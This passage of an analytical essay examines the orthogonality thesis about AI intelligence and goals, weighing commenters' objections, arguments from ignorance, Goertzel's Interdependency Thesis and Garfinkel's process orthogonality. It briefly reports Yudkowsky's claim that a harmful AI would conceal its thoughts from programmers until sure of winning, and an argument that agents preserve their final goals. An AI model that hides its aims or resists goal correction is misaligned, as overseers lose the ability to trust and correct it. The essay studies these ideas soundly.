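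The predicted collapse also doesn't mean that intelligence would become evidence about goals, because goals can be predictable without varying with intelligence. If engineers find that their method gives systems the same goals whatever their intelligence, the forecaster was right to treat intelligence as no evidence. She was wrong about intelligence if they find that goals vary with it, though perhaps reasonable given what she knew.

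The published *General purpose intelligence* omits the Bayesian section and goes straight from the list of things a denier must believe to the conclusion. It keeps part of the section's content in the remark that real teams will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, but it drops the claim about present ignorance and the forecast of a collapse. In the abstract, Armstrong now says that high intelligence "does not allow us to presume" that an artificial agent will be moral, which rules out one inference from intelligence to goals but not all of them.

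### Possibilities and probabilities

A commenter had already objected to the draft's Bayesian section, pointing out that a Bayesian would think in terms of probabilities, while Armstrong had written about what people *could* build. The commenter added that if Armstrong meant we should assign a uniform distribution to the goals of future AIs, "that's clearly wrong".

The commenter didn't say why, but one reason is that a uniform distribution would apply the principle of indifference to every goal. That principle assigns possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to think any of them more likely than the others, and we do have reasons to think some goals more likely. Developers are much more likely to want an AI that answers customers' questions than one that counts grains of sand, and even if they often fail to give an AI the goals they want, their efforts should have some effect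 on the goals it ends up with.

Armstrong did not defend a uniform distribution, and said he would restructure the section. Some philosophers, he explained, argue that a rational being would certainly find the true moral theories, even though we don't know which they are. He had wanted to show that, from our perspective, this is equivalent to the AI's goals ending up anywhere. He had used the word "Bayesian" because ignorance about which morality is true is like any other ignorance.

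Suppose one forecaster is certain that any superintelligence will discover the true morality and act on it. She has ten candidate moralities and thinks each is equally likely to be true. A second forecaster believes that there is no true morality and that a superintelligence will end up with one of the same ten by accident, with equal probability. Both forecasters give each morality a 10% chance of being the one the superintelligence adopts. If only three of the ten would lead it to treat people well, both should put the chance of good treatment at 30%, so the first forecaster's belief in moral truth gives her no extra reason to expect good treatment.

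This is an effective reply to the adviser who says that such a clever mind will see what is right. That should reassure him only if he knows roughly what is right and knows that it favours human beings. One of the draft's commenters thought it plausible that the "ultimate philosopher" would find every goal arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. A machine with that goal might have no particular reason to keep humans around to enjoy the pleasure.

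But the two forecasters agree only about the first superintelligence. Once they see which morality it follows, the first forecaster will be certain that the next one follows the same morality, while the second will still give that a 10% chance. "Anywhere" is also too strong. Hardly anyone thinks morality might require counting the grains of sand on Boracay, so a person who expects superintelligences to find moral truth has ruled out most of Bostrom's stock examples. For that person, intelligence is evidence about goals, because a dim machine might count sand and a superintelligent one would not. Armstrong's answer therefore supports the default claim only if we are as uncertain about what morality requires as we are about what goals machines in general might have, and few people are that uncertain.

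The same commenter had a more practical worry that a typical AI researcher might read the paper, accept that someone *could* build an AI with arbitrary goals, and still think that his own approach would probably produce a benevolent one. Armstrong replied that the paper was a first step, aimed more at philosophers, and promised to try to add a disclaimer that the result was partial.

The default claim does not require all goals to be equally likely. A forecaster can think helpful AIs are far more common than AIs that want to count grains of sand, and still hold that learning how intelligent an AI is should not change her estimates of its goals.

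### Who has to give an argument

Another commenter on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* tentatively suggested that the thesis is "both stronger and weaker than we need", and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims we can infer something about goals from superintelligence, not with Armstrong. In the commenter's view, it is enough to observe that nobody knows anything useful about which goals are compatible with a very great ability to achieve goals. We then have no reason to suppose that this ability leads towards the things we value, or away from them. The commenter thought that naming and defending a thesis makes it sound as though its supporters have to prove something.

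The commenter was thinking of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who expected intelligence and goals to depend on each other in practice. In the commenter's paraphrase, Goertzel argued that a superintelligence would not cover the universe with smiley faces because doing so would be stupid. Another participant doubted that this was a fair summary of his views. Anyone who calls the goal stupid still has to explain why a machine that is good at planning would avoid goals that humans find stupid.

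This is the most direct argument for the default claim, and people follow a similar rule in ordinary life. A pollster who learns a voter's shoe size will normally ignore it when predicting their vote, without first demanding a study showing that the two are unrelated. They are in fact slightly related, because a voter with large shoes is more likely to be a man, and in many countries men and women vote somewhat differently. Ignoring shoe size was still sensible for a pollster who had not thought of this connection, but it was no evidence that the two were unrelated. Similarly, the burden-of-proof argument may justify a forecaster in setting intelligence aside for now, but it cannot establish the independence claim, which is about how AIs' goals will in fact be distributed.

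A critic in the same thread thought this burden had already been met. The critic argued that a superintelligent agent requires a long technological development in a human economy, which narrowly filters its possible goals, so it is not a random sample from the space of possible minds. Learning that an agent is superintelligent is therefore at least partial evidence about its goals, which probably derive from those of its creators. The first commenter accepted this as the kind of specific argument required, but denied that it helped anyone who thinks a superintelligence would reject stupid goals.

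That may have conceded too much. The forecaster already knows that a company will build the AI, and the company's customers and managers will influence the goals of its simplest products as well as those of its superintelligence. Once she has taken the builders into account, learning that the product is superintelligent need not add anything:

P(goal is g | human-built, high intelligence) = P(goal is g | human-built).

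Intelligence would itself be evidence about goals only if the filter worked differently on more capable systems, as it might if companies checked the goals of their most powerful systems more carefully. Otherwise, the critic has given a good reason to expect some goals more than others, but no reason to expect them more from a superintelligence than from a weaker AI made by the same company.

A third participant called the whole position trivial, because someone entirely ignorant of the specifics of an intelligence cannot attribute any qualities to it. This participant argued that the thesis "dissolves" as soon as someone says what sort of intelligence is in question, for instance a learning algorithm that reaches adult human level by absorbing human culture. Armstrong's own forecast of a collapse is similar. Even if the point is trivial, it is worth making, because anyone who infers good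 behaviour from intelligence alone has overlooked it. The more serious difficulty is that nobody is *entirely* ignorant. In 2012 people already knew that AIs would be human products, and that some researchers planned to train them on human examples. So the position has to rest on partial ignorance, specifically on not knowing what difference intelligence makes to goals.

### Knowing that intelligence matters but not how

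According to another comment on the draft, goals are very unlikely to be independent of intelligence. For the two to be unrelated in any practical sense, a potentially huge number of considerations, most of which nobody has thought of, would all have to make no difference. Any one of them could favour some goals over others, and the commenter argued that a further consideration would then be extremely unlikely to restore the balance.

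This seems right if independence means exact equality. Yet a forecaster can accept it completely and keep the default claim, as long as she has no idea *which* goals high intelligence favours. Suppose she thinks that half of all less intelligent AIs treat people well. She is sure that superintelligences will be different, but she gives equal probability to two hypotheses. On the first, 90% of superintelligences treat people well, because understanding people better makes an AI more considerate. On the second, only 10% do, because a more capable AI finds it easier to get what it wants at people's expense. When she learns that a particular AI is superintelligent, her probability that it will treat people well is

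(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5,

which is what it was before. She is certain that the independence claim is false, and intelligence still gives her no information about how this AI will treat people.

This is the strongest form of the position, because its defender has to claim only that the reasons for expecting intelligence to improve an AI's goals are about as good as the reasons for expecting the opposite. That is easier to defend than the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated. Armstrong gives an example of a consideration that people too readily count on one side. Some of those who expect superintelligences to converge on a few goals assume that designers will be unable to control which goals their AIs end up with. He asks why this would lead to convergence rather than divergence, since accidents and faulty programming could just as well give AIs a much wider range of goals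 than anyone intended.

This conclusion depends on the balance, however, so the forecaster needs a reason to think it holds. If she gave the first hypothesis 60% instead of 50%, the same calculation would give 58%, and learning that an AI was superintelligent would be mildly good news. Since the reasons on the two sides are unlikely to be exactly equal, she can usually claim at most that an AI's intelligence is weak evidence about its goals.

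A single observation could also change her estimate a lot. Suppose the first superintelligence she observes treats people well, and that under either hypothesis, how each one treats people is independent of how the others do. She should then raise her probability for the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%, and her probability that the next superintelligence will treat people well from 50% to 82%. A forecaster who knew from the start that half of superintelligences treat people well would have stayed at 50%.

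## The case that ignorance supports no confident claim either way

A forecaster who has no idea how intelligence affects goals may reasonably leave any effect out of her estimate for now, but declaring that there is no effect is a further claim. Knowing of no constraint does not entail knowing that none exists. A constraint here is any fact that makes highly intelligent systems much more likely to have some final goals than others. Whether one exists is a fact about machines, and it is not settled by the current state of human knowledge, which a single discovery could change.

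*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* finds this ambiguity even in the possibility claim. Defenders could mean that nobody knows of a proof or physical law tying intelligence tightly to motivation, which the essay considers too trivial to need an argument. Or they could mean that no such law exists. The essay compares such a law to the one relating an object's mass to its gravitational pull, which would have looked wildly improbable as a guess long before anyone discovered it. The comparison shows that a strict link between intelligence and goals could exist without anyone suspecting it, but it gives little reason to expect one, since most of the laws people might have guessed would have been wrong.

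In the discussion under the 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence*, one participant dismissed the thesis as "trivially correct" because we can't attribute any qualities to an intelligence we know nothing about. But having goals that vary independently of intelligence is also a quality, so someone that ignorant can't say either that an AI's intelligence will make it good or that it will make no difference to its goals.

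Armstrong agreed that nobody knows enough to rule out the possibility that the ability needed for self-improvement leads every AI to one goal, but he still hoped to show that this was very unlikely. The commenter who had suggested this possibility said the draft had left their own, higher estimate of its likelihood largely unchanged. Another reader found the thesis plausible on one picture of how AI might develop, but did not think "our current state of ignorance" allowed anyone to rule out convergence.

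### Defending possibility and asserting likelihood

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses advocates of a "motte and bailey" argument. Someone using this tactic makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenge has passed.

The essay distinguishes a modest claim, the possibility claim, from two bolder ones. The first bolder claim is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, which according to the essay is plausible but needs its own evidence. The second is the independence claim, from which people conclude that an AI's goals are effectively a random draw from a huge space and almost certainly incompatible with human life. Geraschenko had made a similar complaint on Arbital six years earlier.

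The essay's author partly blames the wording of the original papers. Armstrong says that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, and the essay's author expects readers to naturally take this to mean that an intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any final goal. A commenter replied that such readers don't know what "constraint" means. The commenter is right about the word, because a law that permits people to keep tigers doesn't constrain them from keeping tigers, even if few people keep them. The essay's author answered that misreadings still matter if they influence where people give money or which careers they choose.

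The author ran two informal polls to find out how common the misreading is. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. Someone then pointed out that they might have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". The respondents were also not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true proportion could easily have been anywhere between about 60% and 98%. A second poll with different wording pointed the other way, with 10 of 13 people choosing options that described theoretical possibility. But an early comment had called the statistical reading clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. The author guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible) familiar with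 the thesis held the independence reading, but the polls hardly justify even that much precision.

Published examples are better evidence that the misreading occurs, but they don't show how often. The essay cites a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues that cites Bostrom for the statement that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". It also cites the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote of one scenario that the AI's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's. This second example is weaker because MacAskill was summarising a scenario that people associate with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and because an AI's aims could differ from ours even if they depended closely on its intelligence.

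Several commenters denied that experts argue from the thesis alone. One called it "one little ingredient" of the case for worrying about AI. Other ingredients include instrumental convergence and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. A critic then cited an apparent counterexample, a short argument that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan. It starts with the thesis, adds instrumental convergence and rapid gains in ability, and concludes that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. The critic objected that this shows only that AI will not *necessarily* be friendly. Cars could in principle be given any goals too, the critic said, but we learn next to nothing from that about the goals real cars will have. Another commenter pointed out that in his next sentence Yudkowsky says there are further reasons why the problem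 might be hard, which the critic admitted not having seen.

So the charge of deliberate switching is weak, but readers did confuse the claims. One wrote that until reading the essay they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned. Another had never considered the difference between no known law and almost no correlation. They thought the word "orthogonality" had suggested almost no correlation because it brought perpendicular vectors to mind.

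The commenter who had called the thesis one ingredient also distinguished two claims that the polls combined. The first is that intelligence and goals have no statistical relationship across the space of all possible intelligent algorithms, and the second is that an AGI made by human programmers will have a goal picked uniformly at random. The commenter accepted something like the first but thought the second much less probable, despite being pessimistic about AGI. The essay's author replied that a statistical relationship makes no sense until one imagines the space filled with actual instances. For a forecaster, the relevant instances are the AIs that people will build, and ignorance about those AIs is weak grounds for assuming that their intelligence and goals are uncorrelated.

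### When an argument from ignorance works

Arguing from ignorance means inferring that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. Logic textbooks usually list this as a fallacy. Armstrong comes close to it in his draft when he says that we can assume the thesis is established for theoretical agents "until such time as someone comes up with" an impossible goal and strong arguments for its impossibility.

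Specialists disagree about whether all such arguments are bad. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), a conference paper on the dispute, reports that the theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst reject every instance, while the logician Douglas Walton accepts some. In *Arguments From Ignorance* (1995), Walton finds respectable uses in everyday conversation and notorious abuses, such as the Salem witch trials.

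Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, contrast a terrible argument, "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", with one that may be good, "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". Both rely on a failure to find something, so that alone can't explain why the ghost argument is bad. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had already concluded that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones.

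According to Walton, a good argument from ignorance also needs the premise that we would know if the claim were true. If a timetable does not list Hatfield among a train's stops, a passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there, because timetables normally list every stop. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, prefers to ask whether we can reasonably expect that reliable evidence of the claim would be available to us if it were true. His example is the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. After 1,200 inspectors had searched for 15 months, the British prime minister Tony Blair accepted that there had been no stockpiles ready for use. Blair's conclusion was reasonable only if such a large search would probably have found any that existed.

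The same test applies when the missing evidence is a denial. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking whether Smith is coming to a staff picnic and being told that he hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no evidence either way if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith must be coming. In between, confidence should rise with the number of replies. In an experiment with 72 students, they found that people judge such arguments by their content. On a scale from 0 to 10, students gave 6.2 to the argument that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent, and 4.0 to the argument that it was absent because the catalogue did not list it as there.

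This also limits what the burden of proof can settle between the forecaster's two advisers. Hahn and colleagues argue that the charge of "shifting the burden of proof" labels weak arguments from ignorance without explaining why they are weak. If a failure to find something is good evidence, whoever cites it has given a reason and so met the burden.

### What a failed search is worth

Probability theory makes the test exact. Let p be the prior, the forecaster's probability that a constraint exists before she hears the results of a search. Let d be the chance that the search would have found the constraint if it exists, and assume that a search never reports a constraint that isn't there. There are then two ways for a search to find nothing. Either a constraint exists and the search missed it, with probability p(1 − d), or there is none, with probability 1 − p. After an unsuccessful search,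 the probability that a constraint exists is therefore

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p].

Suppose the forecaster starts at 50%. If the search had a 90% chance of finding a constraint, an empty result should bring her down to about 9%. If it had a 10% chance, she should only come down to about 47%. Other starting points give the following results:

| Prior probability of a constraint | After an empty search with d = 0.1 | With d = 0.5 | With d = 0.9 |
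|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

An empty search always lowers the probability, as long as d is above zero and the forecaster wasn't already certain. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses this to argue against the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If bears usually leave tracks in the snow, then looking around a cabin and finding none is some evidence that no bear has visited. But he adds that this only works if someone has looked. If nobody has checked whether a drug has harmful side effects, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that it is safe.

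The forecaster may also be unsure how good the search was. If she thinks d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, she should use the average, 0.5, which gives 33%. The result of the search is therefore still useful evidence, but her doubt about the search's quality means it cannot justify great confidence.

### How well anyone has searched

The right value of d depends on which claim a constraint would refute. For the possibility claim about simple goals, the search has been fairly good. An obstacle to a brilliant paperclip maker existing would probably have to show up as something it could not work out or do. Philosophers and AI theorists can look for such an obstacle by thinking, and many had a motive to find one. Their failure to find one is real evidence that none exists, and a value of d well above 0.5 seems defensible. They have found some small constraints, such as those on circular preferences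 and on goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, so the method can detect something, but these findings also support Geraschenko's expectation that people will find more.

Thinking is a much worse way to discover which goals will be common among the AIs people build, because that depends on facts about designs, training and customers, many of which nobody knew when Bostrom and Armstrong wrote. Armstrong's imagined super-agents and million-year research projects cannot supply those facts. Similarly, an imaginary trial can't show that a drug is safe, because it can't detect a side effect its author hasn't thought of. For constraints of this kind, the early arguments probably have a d closer to 0.1 than to 0.9, and perhaps close to zero.

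Hinton distinguishes cases where some relevant data are known to be missing, cases where some may be missing, and cases where the data could never be complete. He thinks an argument from ignorance looks very weak in the first case. His example, taken from Walton, is an argument that Aristotle never discussed some subject because it does not appear in his surviving works, when we know that others are lost. A forecaster predicting the goals of superintelligent machines knows that she is missing the most relevant data, since she has had no such machines to examine. Her data could also never be complete, because no one could examine every possible design, just as no drug trial can include all future patients.

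The minds we usually call intelligent all came from evolution on Earth, and according to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, this is evidence in two directions. A mind with a different origin might have quite different motives, which would suggest a weak link between intelligence and goals. Or perhaps only evolution, or a close imitation of it, can produce such minds, in which case AIs might share many of our motives. Observing more humans will not show which is true, because they all have the same origin.

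Several poor searches can add up to a good one. If ten independent searches each have a 10% chance of finding a constraint if one exists, together they have a 65% chance. If all ten fail, a forecaster who started with a 50% probability that a constraint exists should lower it to 26%. But searches by ten philosophers who rely on the same intuitions and imagine the same sort of agent aren't independent. Whatever the first one overlooks, the others will probably overlook too, so the combined chance may be little better than 10%. Experiments on AI systems are a different kind of search, so their results can add much more, depending on how closely those systems resemble the ones the forecaster is asking about.

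### How an unconsidered fact breaks the symmetry

The objection so far allows that intelligence may put no limits on an AGI's goals. The commenter on Armstrong's draft who thought goals very unlikely to be independent of intelligence went further, arguing that any design feature nobody had considered could "break the symmetry between different goals".

For example, if there are 300 such features, and each independently has only a 1% chance of favouring some goals, the chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Another critic of the draft made the same point about Armstrong's list of things that a denier must believe. The items on the list are strong claims about any particular goal, but the denier only has to say that they hold for *some* goal, which is a weaker claim than it looks because many different goals could make it true.

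The commenter gave the speed of light as an example of such a feature. A very powerful AI might consist of many parts some distance apart. If signals take a thousandth of a second to travel between them and each part performs a billion steps per second, a part will perform a million steps before a message arrives. The parts must therefore act on their own much of the time and still work together. The commenter suggested that some systems of values would lead the parts into conflict, and that there are only a few good ways to avoid this. In the commenter's view, morality is a similar solution that human societies found to a similar problem.

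This could well be a real constraint, but it is much narrower than the commenter suggests. Parts that all want paperclips, and know that they all do, have little to fight about. If they need rules for cooperating, those rules need not protect anyone outside the system. In another thread under the draft, a participant pointed out that many hunter-gatherer groups are loyal to their own members and almost constantly at war with their neighbours.

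Many small effects wouldn't simply cancel out, either. Imagine 100 unknown features, each of which either multiplies or divides the odds that a superintelligence treats people well by 1.1, with the direction decided by a coin toss. An exact balance is unlikely. Typically, about ten more features will push one way than the other, which changes the odds by a factor of about 2.6 and turns a probability of 50% into about 72% or 28%. A link of that size between intelligence and goals would matter, even if a forecaster who can't tell its direction stays at 50%.

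However, the symmetry-breaking argument doesn't support the rival claim that intelligence favours one particular set of goals. It can't even show that the link between intelligence and goals is strong, because a hundred features that each changed the odds by a thousandth would typically change them by only about 1% in total.

### Confidence that AI will be benign

People who expect a superintelligence to be kind often point out that nobody has proved it could be otherwise, or that nobody has shown intelligence and morality to be separate. These are arguments from ignorance too. If there is a 50% prior probability that highly intelligent AIs tend to have harmful goals, and a search would have a 10% chance of finding that tendency if it existed, then finding nothing lowers the probability only to 47%.

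The chance of detecting harmful goals in an AI might be particularly low. Stephens imagines sharing his cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. Snow without tracks is then no longer evidence that no bear has visited. Yudkowsky argued to Caplan that an AI with harmful goals would want to hide its real thoughts from its programmers and give no sign of them until it was nearly certain to win. If he is right and the AI is good at hiding, its well-behaved answers would be little evidence that its goals are harmless. But snow without tracks is not evidence *for* a bear either, so a pessimist can't count good behaviour as a sign of concealment unless harmful AIs are more likely than harmless ones to behave well.

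Anyone who expects intelligence to guarantee good behaviour needs to know that intelligence constrains goals and that the constraint favours human beings. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 47% chance that a constraint exists, and that if it does, it is equally likely to favour treating people well or badly. There is then about a 24% chance of a constraint that favours treating people well, and the same chance of one that favours treating them badly.

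The objection does not apply to people who have positive evidence. A developer who can show that a training method reliably produces helpful systems isn't arguing from ignorance, and neither is a critic who can show that it produces deceptive ones. But neither can treat the other's lack of proof as proof of their own view.

### Caution without confidence

Many people who worry about AI would accept all this but say it changes nothing. A commenter on the draft asked Armstrong why he wanted to show that convergence was "very unlikely" when he could argue directly that a capable AI *may not* turn out to be moral. Armstrong had said he hoped sceptical philosophers would finish the paper thinking "maybe it's worth worrying about", and the weaker claim would be enough for that.

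Walton says that if you don't know that a gun is unloaded, it may be prudent to assume that it is loaded, and he counts this as a reasonable argument from ignorance. Hinton disagrees, because we infer only that the gun *might* be loaded and act accordingly. Whether an action is prudent is a separate question from whether a belief is reasonable, since even someone who remembers taking the bullets out does not point the gun at people.

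The same distinction appears in law, where Tuzet (2015) argues that absence of evidence can support conclusions both about what is plausibly true and about what a court should *take* as true. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* defends the related view that some arguments from ignorance are good even where nobody could expect the truth to be known. Under the presumption of innocence, for example, a court can acquit for lack of proof without believing that the defendant is innocent. Courts presume innocence partly because punishing an innocent person is such a serious mistake. If the default claim is such a presumption, it can give a developer reason not to rely on intelligence to make an AI safe, but it gives no reason to be confident that intelligence and goals are unrelated.

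Caution can be right even when disaster is improbable. Suppose a disaster caused by an AI's goals would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and safety checks that cost 10 units would halve its probability. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster without the checks, the expected loss is 100 units without them and 60 with them (50 from the remaining risk and 10 for the checks). She should therefore run the checks, even though she thinks the AI will probably be fine. She can reach this conclusion without believing that intelligence puts no limits on goals, as long as she believes she can't rely on such limits to protect her.

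But she does need a probability. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is 10 without the checks and 15 with them, so she should not pay for them. They are worth paying for only if the chance is above 2%. The possibility claim removes one reason for putting the chance at zero, but it can't show that the chance is above 2%. To estimate the chance, she needs evidence about how people will build AI, how well they can control its goals, and what happens when they fail.

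Someone could reply that the loss would be far greater than 1,000 units. If it were a million, the checks would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.002%. Hinton compares Walton's gun to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is terrible. Like the wager, this reply makes almost any imaginable disaster a reason to act, including disasters that the checks themselves might cause by delaying a useful technology or giving people a false sense of security. At such low probabilities, whether the checks are worthwhile depends on small differences between numbers that nobody knows.

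A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gave a better reason why small probabilities might matter. Many groups will start many AGIs, and things could go well a thousand times and then go badly. If each of 1,000 systems independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The commenter therefore thought that the exact version of the thesis made little difference to how worried people should be. It makes some difference, because a constraint would affect all the systems at once. If there is a 50% chance that a constraint makes them all safe, the chance of a disaster falls to 32%. That still justifies a lot of caution, but the 0.1% figure again has to come from somewhere other than the thesis.

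The reply also concedes that the strength of the evidence determines how much priority AI should get. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accepts that any uncertainty about whether AI will be friendly is a reason for some concern, but says that the more confident we are that it will be friendly, the more we should favour other problems. In the earlier example, suppose a donor could instead spend her 10 units on preventing a loss of 20 from some other cause. At a 10% chance of an AI disaster, the safety checks prevent an expected loss of 50, so she should fund them. At 3%, they prevent an expected loss of 15, which is still more than they cost, but she should fund the other project because it prevents a larger loss.

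## The case that the way AI is built links its goals to its abilities

Forecasters know that human organisations will build AI and will want something from it, and they know which methods those organisations use today. Some critics think we already know too much for the default claim to hold. They grant that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but say that many things could exist that nobody will ever make.

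### Goertzel's Interdependency Thesis

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel put this view to Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. Goertzel allowed that Bostrom's thesis may be true, but he didn't think possibility "in principle" mattered. He cared whether every combination of intelligence level and final goal is likely in practice, and he doubted it.

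His alternative, the Interdependency Thesis, is that intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent". He expected different levels of intelligence in the actual world to come with different probability distributions over final goals. This contradicts the independence claim but not the possibility claim.

Goertzel's main example was Bostrom's remark that a machine that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. He objected that Bostrom gives no evidence for this. Computing pi is a fairly simple operation that may not need superintelligence, so he thought it an unlikely goal for a superintelligence. He argued that if someone built one with this goal and connected it to the real world, the goal would very likely get "subverted" and the machine would pursue something less idiotic. He thought Bostrom's basic error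 was to treat intelligence as if it existed in a "mathematical vacuum", apart from the messy probabilities of real life.

The complaint about missing evidence is fair, but the rest of the example is weak. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that people already devote their lives to pi, proving its properties, inventing algorithms for it and building supercomputers to calculate it. Anyone who wants as many digits as possible can always use better mathematics and hardware, so a superintelligence would have plenty to do. Goertzel also doesn't explain what would subvert the goal.

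Muehlhauser asked why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it. Bostrom had argued that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Muehlhauser suggested replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimization power", roughly the ability to shape the world to one's preferences, whatever those are. A machine with a lot of this power and the final goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous maths problem, would simply be very good at solving it. What humans want is complex and fragile, and people are confused about it, so he thought a superhuman AGI would almost certainly optimise for something else.

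Muehlhauser's first reply rebuts the idea that a superintelligence would outgrow a silly goal, but an agent's reasons for keeping a goal don't determine which goal its makers give it. He also made a prediction about the building process when he argued that people will fail to install human values because those values are complicated. He and Goertzel both expected the process to favour some goals, but they disagreed about which.

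Goertzel answered that seeing a superhuman mind as an "optimization power" is like a dog seeing a human as an "eating and mating power". He doubted that it would be useful to describe such a mind as optimising anything. If he is right, that is a problem for his own thesis too, because a mind's intelligence can't depend on final goals it doesn't have.

He ended by saying that both sides had strong intuitions but could rationally defend only much weaker claims. He felt sure that OpenCog, his own AGI project, could produce a benevolent intelligence, but he could fully argue only that it "might turn out benevolent if raised properly". The dialogue therefore states the Interdependency Thesis clearly but gives rather little support for it.

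### A filter on possible minds

Some comments on Armstrong's 2012 draft describe a mechanism that Goertzel left out. The critic who called a superintelligence the product of a long development in a human economy predicted that its goals would cluster tightly around those that are both economically useful and achievable. The critic expected two main clusters: profit maximisation, because markets reward it, and human-centred goals, because culture favours them. As evidence, the critic cited existing systems and research programmes, arguing that researchers who copy the brain should end up with human-like designs and that OpenCog's developers were aiming for human-centred goals without copying it.

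According to a comment in the discussion of *General purpose intelligence*, the space of all possible minds is about as relevant to the AIs people will actually make as the space of all arrangements of a person's molecules is to the children that person might have. Almost none of these arrangements would be alive. Someone who wants to know what the children will be like looks at the parents, and would learn nothing from counting the arrangements.

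This is a good objection to anyone who treats an AI's goals as a random draw from everything possible. But the comparison with parents makes the position look stronger than it is, because parents pass on their genes by a reliable mechanism that works whether or not they understand it, while developers have to find a way to pass on their aims. The comparison also doesn't settle whether intelligence is evidence about goals. Someone who knows the parents well may learn little about whether their child is kind from hearing that she is clever.

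The economic filter can make an AI's intelligence evidence about its goals if the filter affects more capable systems differently. Suppose that companies give commercially useful goals to 80% of their AIs, and hobbyists give them to 20% of theirs. Each group builds half of the weaker AIs, but highly intelligent ones are expensive, so companies build 95% of those. Then 50% of the weaker AIs have commercially useful goals, compared with 77% of the highly intelligent ones. Intelligence is evidence here only because it is correlated with who built the AI. A forecaster who already knows that a company built the AI would put the probability of commercially useful goals at 80%, however intelligent the AI is.

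To find a link that survives this knowledge, she has to look inside the company at how its engineers make a system more capable.

### Process orthogonality

Even if two properties can occur in any combination, the process that usually produces them may change both at once. Beer, for example, can be strong or weak, and sweet or dry, in any combination. But yeast makes alcohol by consuming sugar, so a batch gets stronger and less sweet as it ferments. Someone comparing samples taken from one batch as it ferments could tell a good deal about their sweetness from their strength, even though other brewers sell strong sweet beer.

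Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, applies this distinction to AI. He rejects what he calls the "process orthogonality thesis", the claim that developers give a system its abilities and its goals through two independent processes. His counterexamples include a thermostat, the chess computer Deep Blue, the game-playing system OpenAI Five and the human brain.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question-and-answer thread, Garfinkel argued that developers, learning algorithms and evolution all produce agents through a series of changes, such as code edits, network updates or genetic mutations. If process orthogonality were true, we could draw a fairly clean line between changes that affect what an agent can do and those that affect what it is trying to do. He thinks many changes affect both. Human evolution has no separate "capability genes" and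 "goal genes", and when developers train an agent by reward and penalty, its goals and abilities take shape together.

He allows for exceptions. Faster hardware helps people build capable agents for all sorts of purposes. Someone might also turn Deep Blue into a program that appears to be trying to lose by inserting a minus sign into its code. It would probably be worse at losing than it was at winning, but it might still be pretty capable.

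A toy model shows how a system's intelligence could be evidence about its goals under such a process. Suppose each round of training makes a system more capable, and also has a 20% chance of replacing whatever stray goal the system has with the goal that training rewards. The chance that it has the rewarded goal is 67% after five rounds and 99% after twenty, though no stray goal is ever ruled out. A forecaster who learns that a system is highly capable can infer that its makers trained it for many rounds, and should therefore become more confident that it has the rewarded goal. This holds even if she knows which company built it, as long as she doesn't know how long the training lasted.

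The conclusion is built into the model. If more capable systems were instead better at finding unintended ways to earn reward, further training could make them less likely to have the goal developers intended. Garfinkel's argument gives a reason to expect *some* relationship between abilities and goals in trained systems, but the direction and strength of that relationship depend on the training.

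A participant in the thread objected that general learning methods seem to support process orthogonality. DeepMind, for example, had used the same method to train agents on many different Atari games. The method could train an agent to maximize whatever score a programmer chose, which is good evidence that people can use it to build agents with many different goals. But an agent that had learned one game had abilities suited to that game, and changing its goal to winning a different game would not have made it good at the new one.

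The same participant raised the harder problem that the orthogonality thesis covers only final goals, so a link between abilities and instrumental goals does not count against it. As Deep Blue's designers improved it, they changed its instrumental goals, such as controlling certain squares, but its one final goal was still to win at chess. Garfinkel replied that the distinction between final and instrumental goals is fuzzy in practice. He counts something as an agent's goal if it is sometimes useful to think of the agent as trying to achieve it, and he doubts that there is a definite answer to which of his cat's goals are final.

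The objection is right about Deep Blue, whose designers decided in advance what winning meant. It is less convincing for a system whose aims were never written down but acquired along with everything else it learned. If such a system has a final goal distinct from the rewards its trainers gave it, that goal also came from training.

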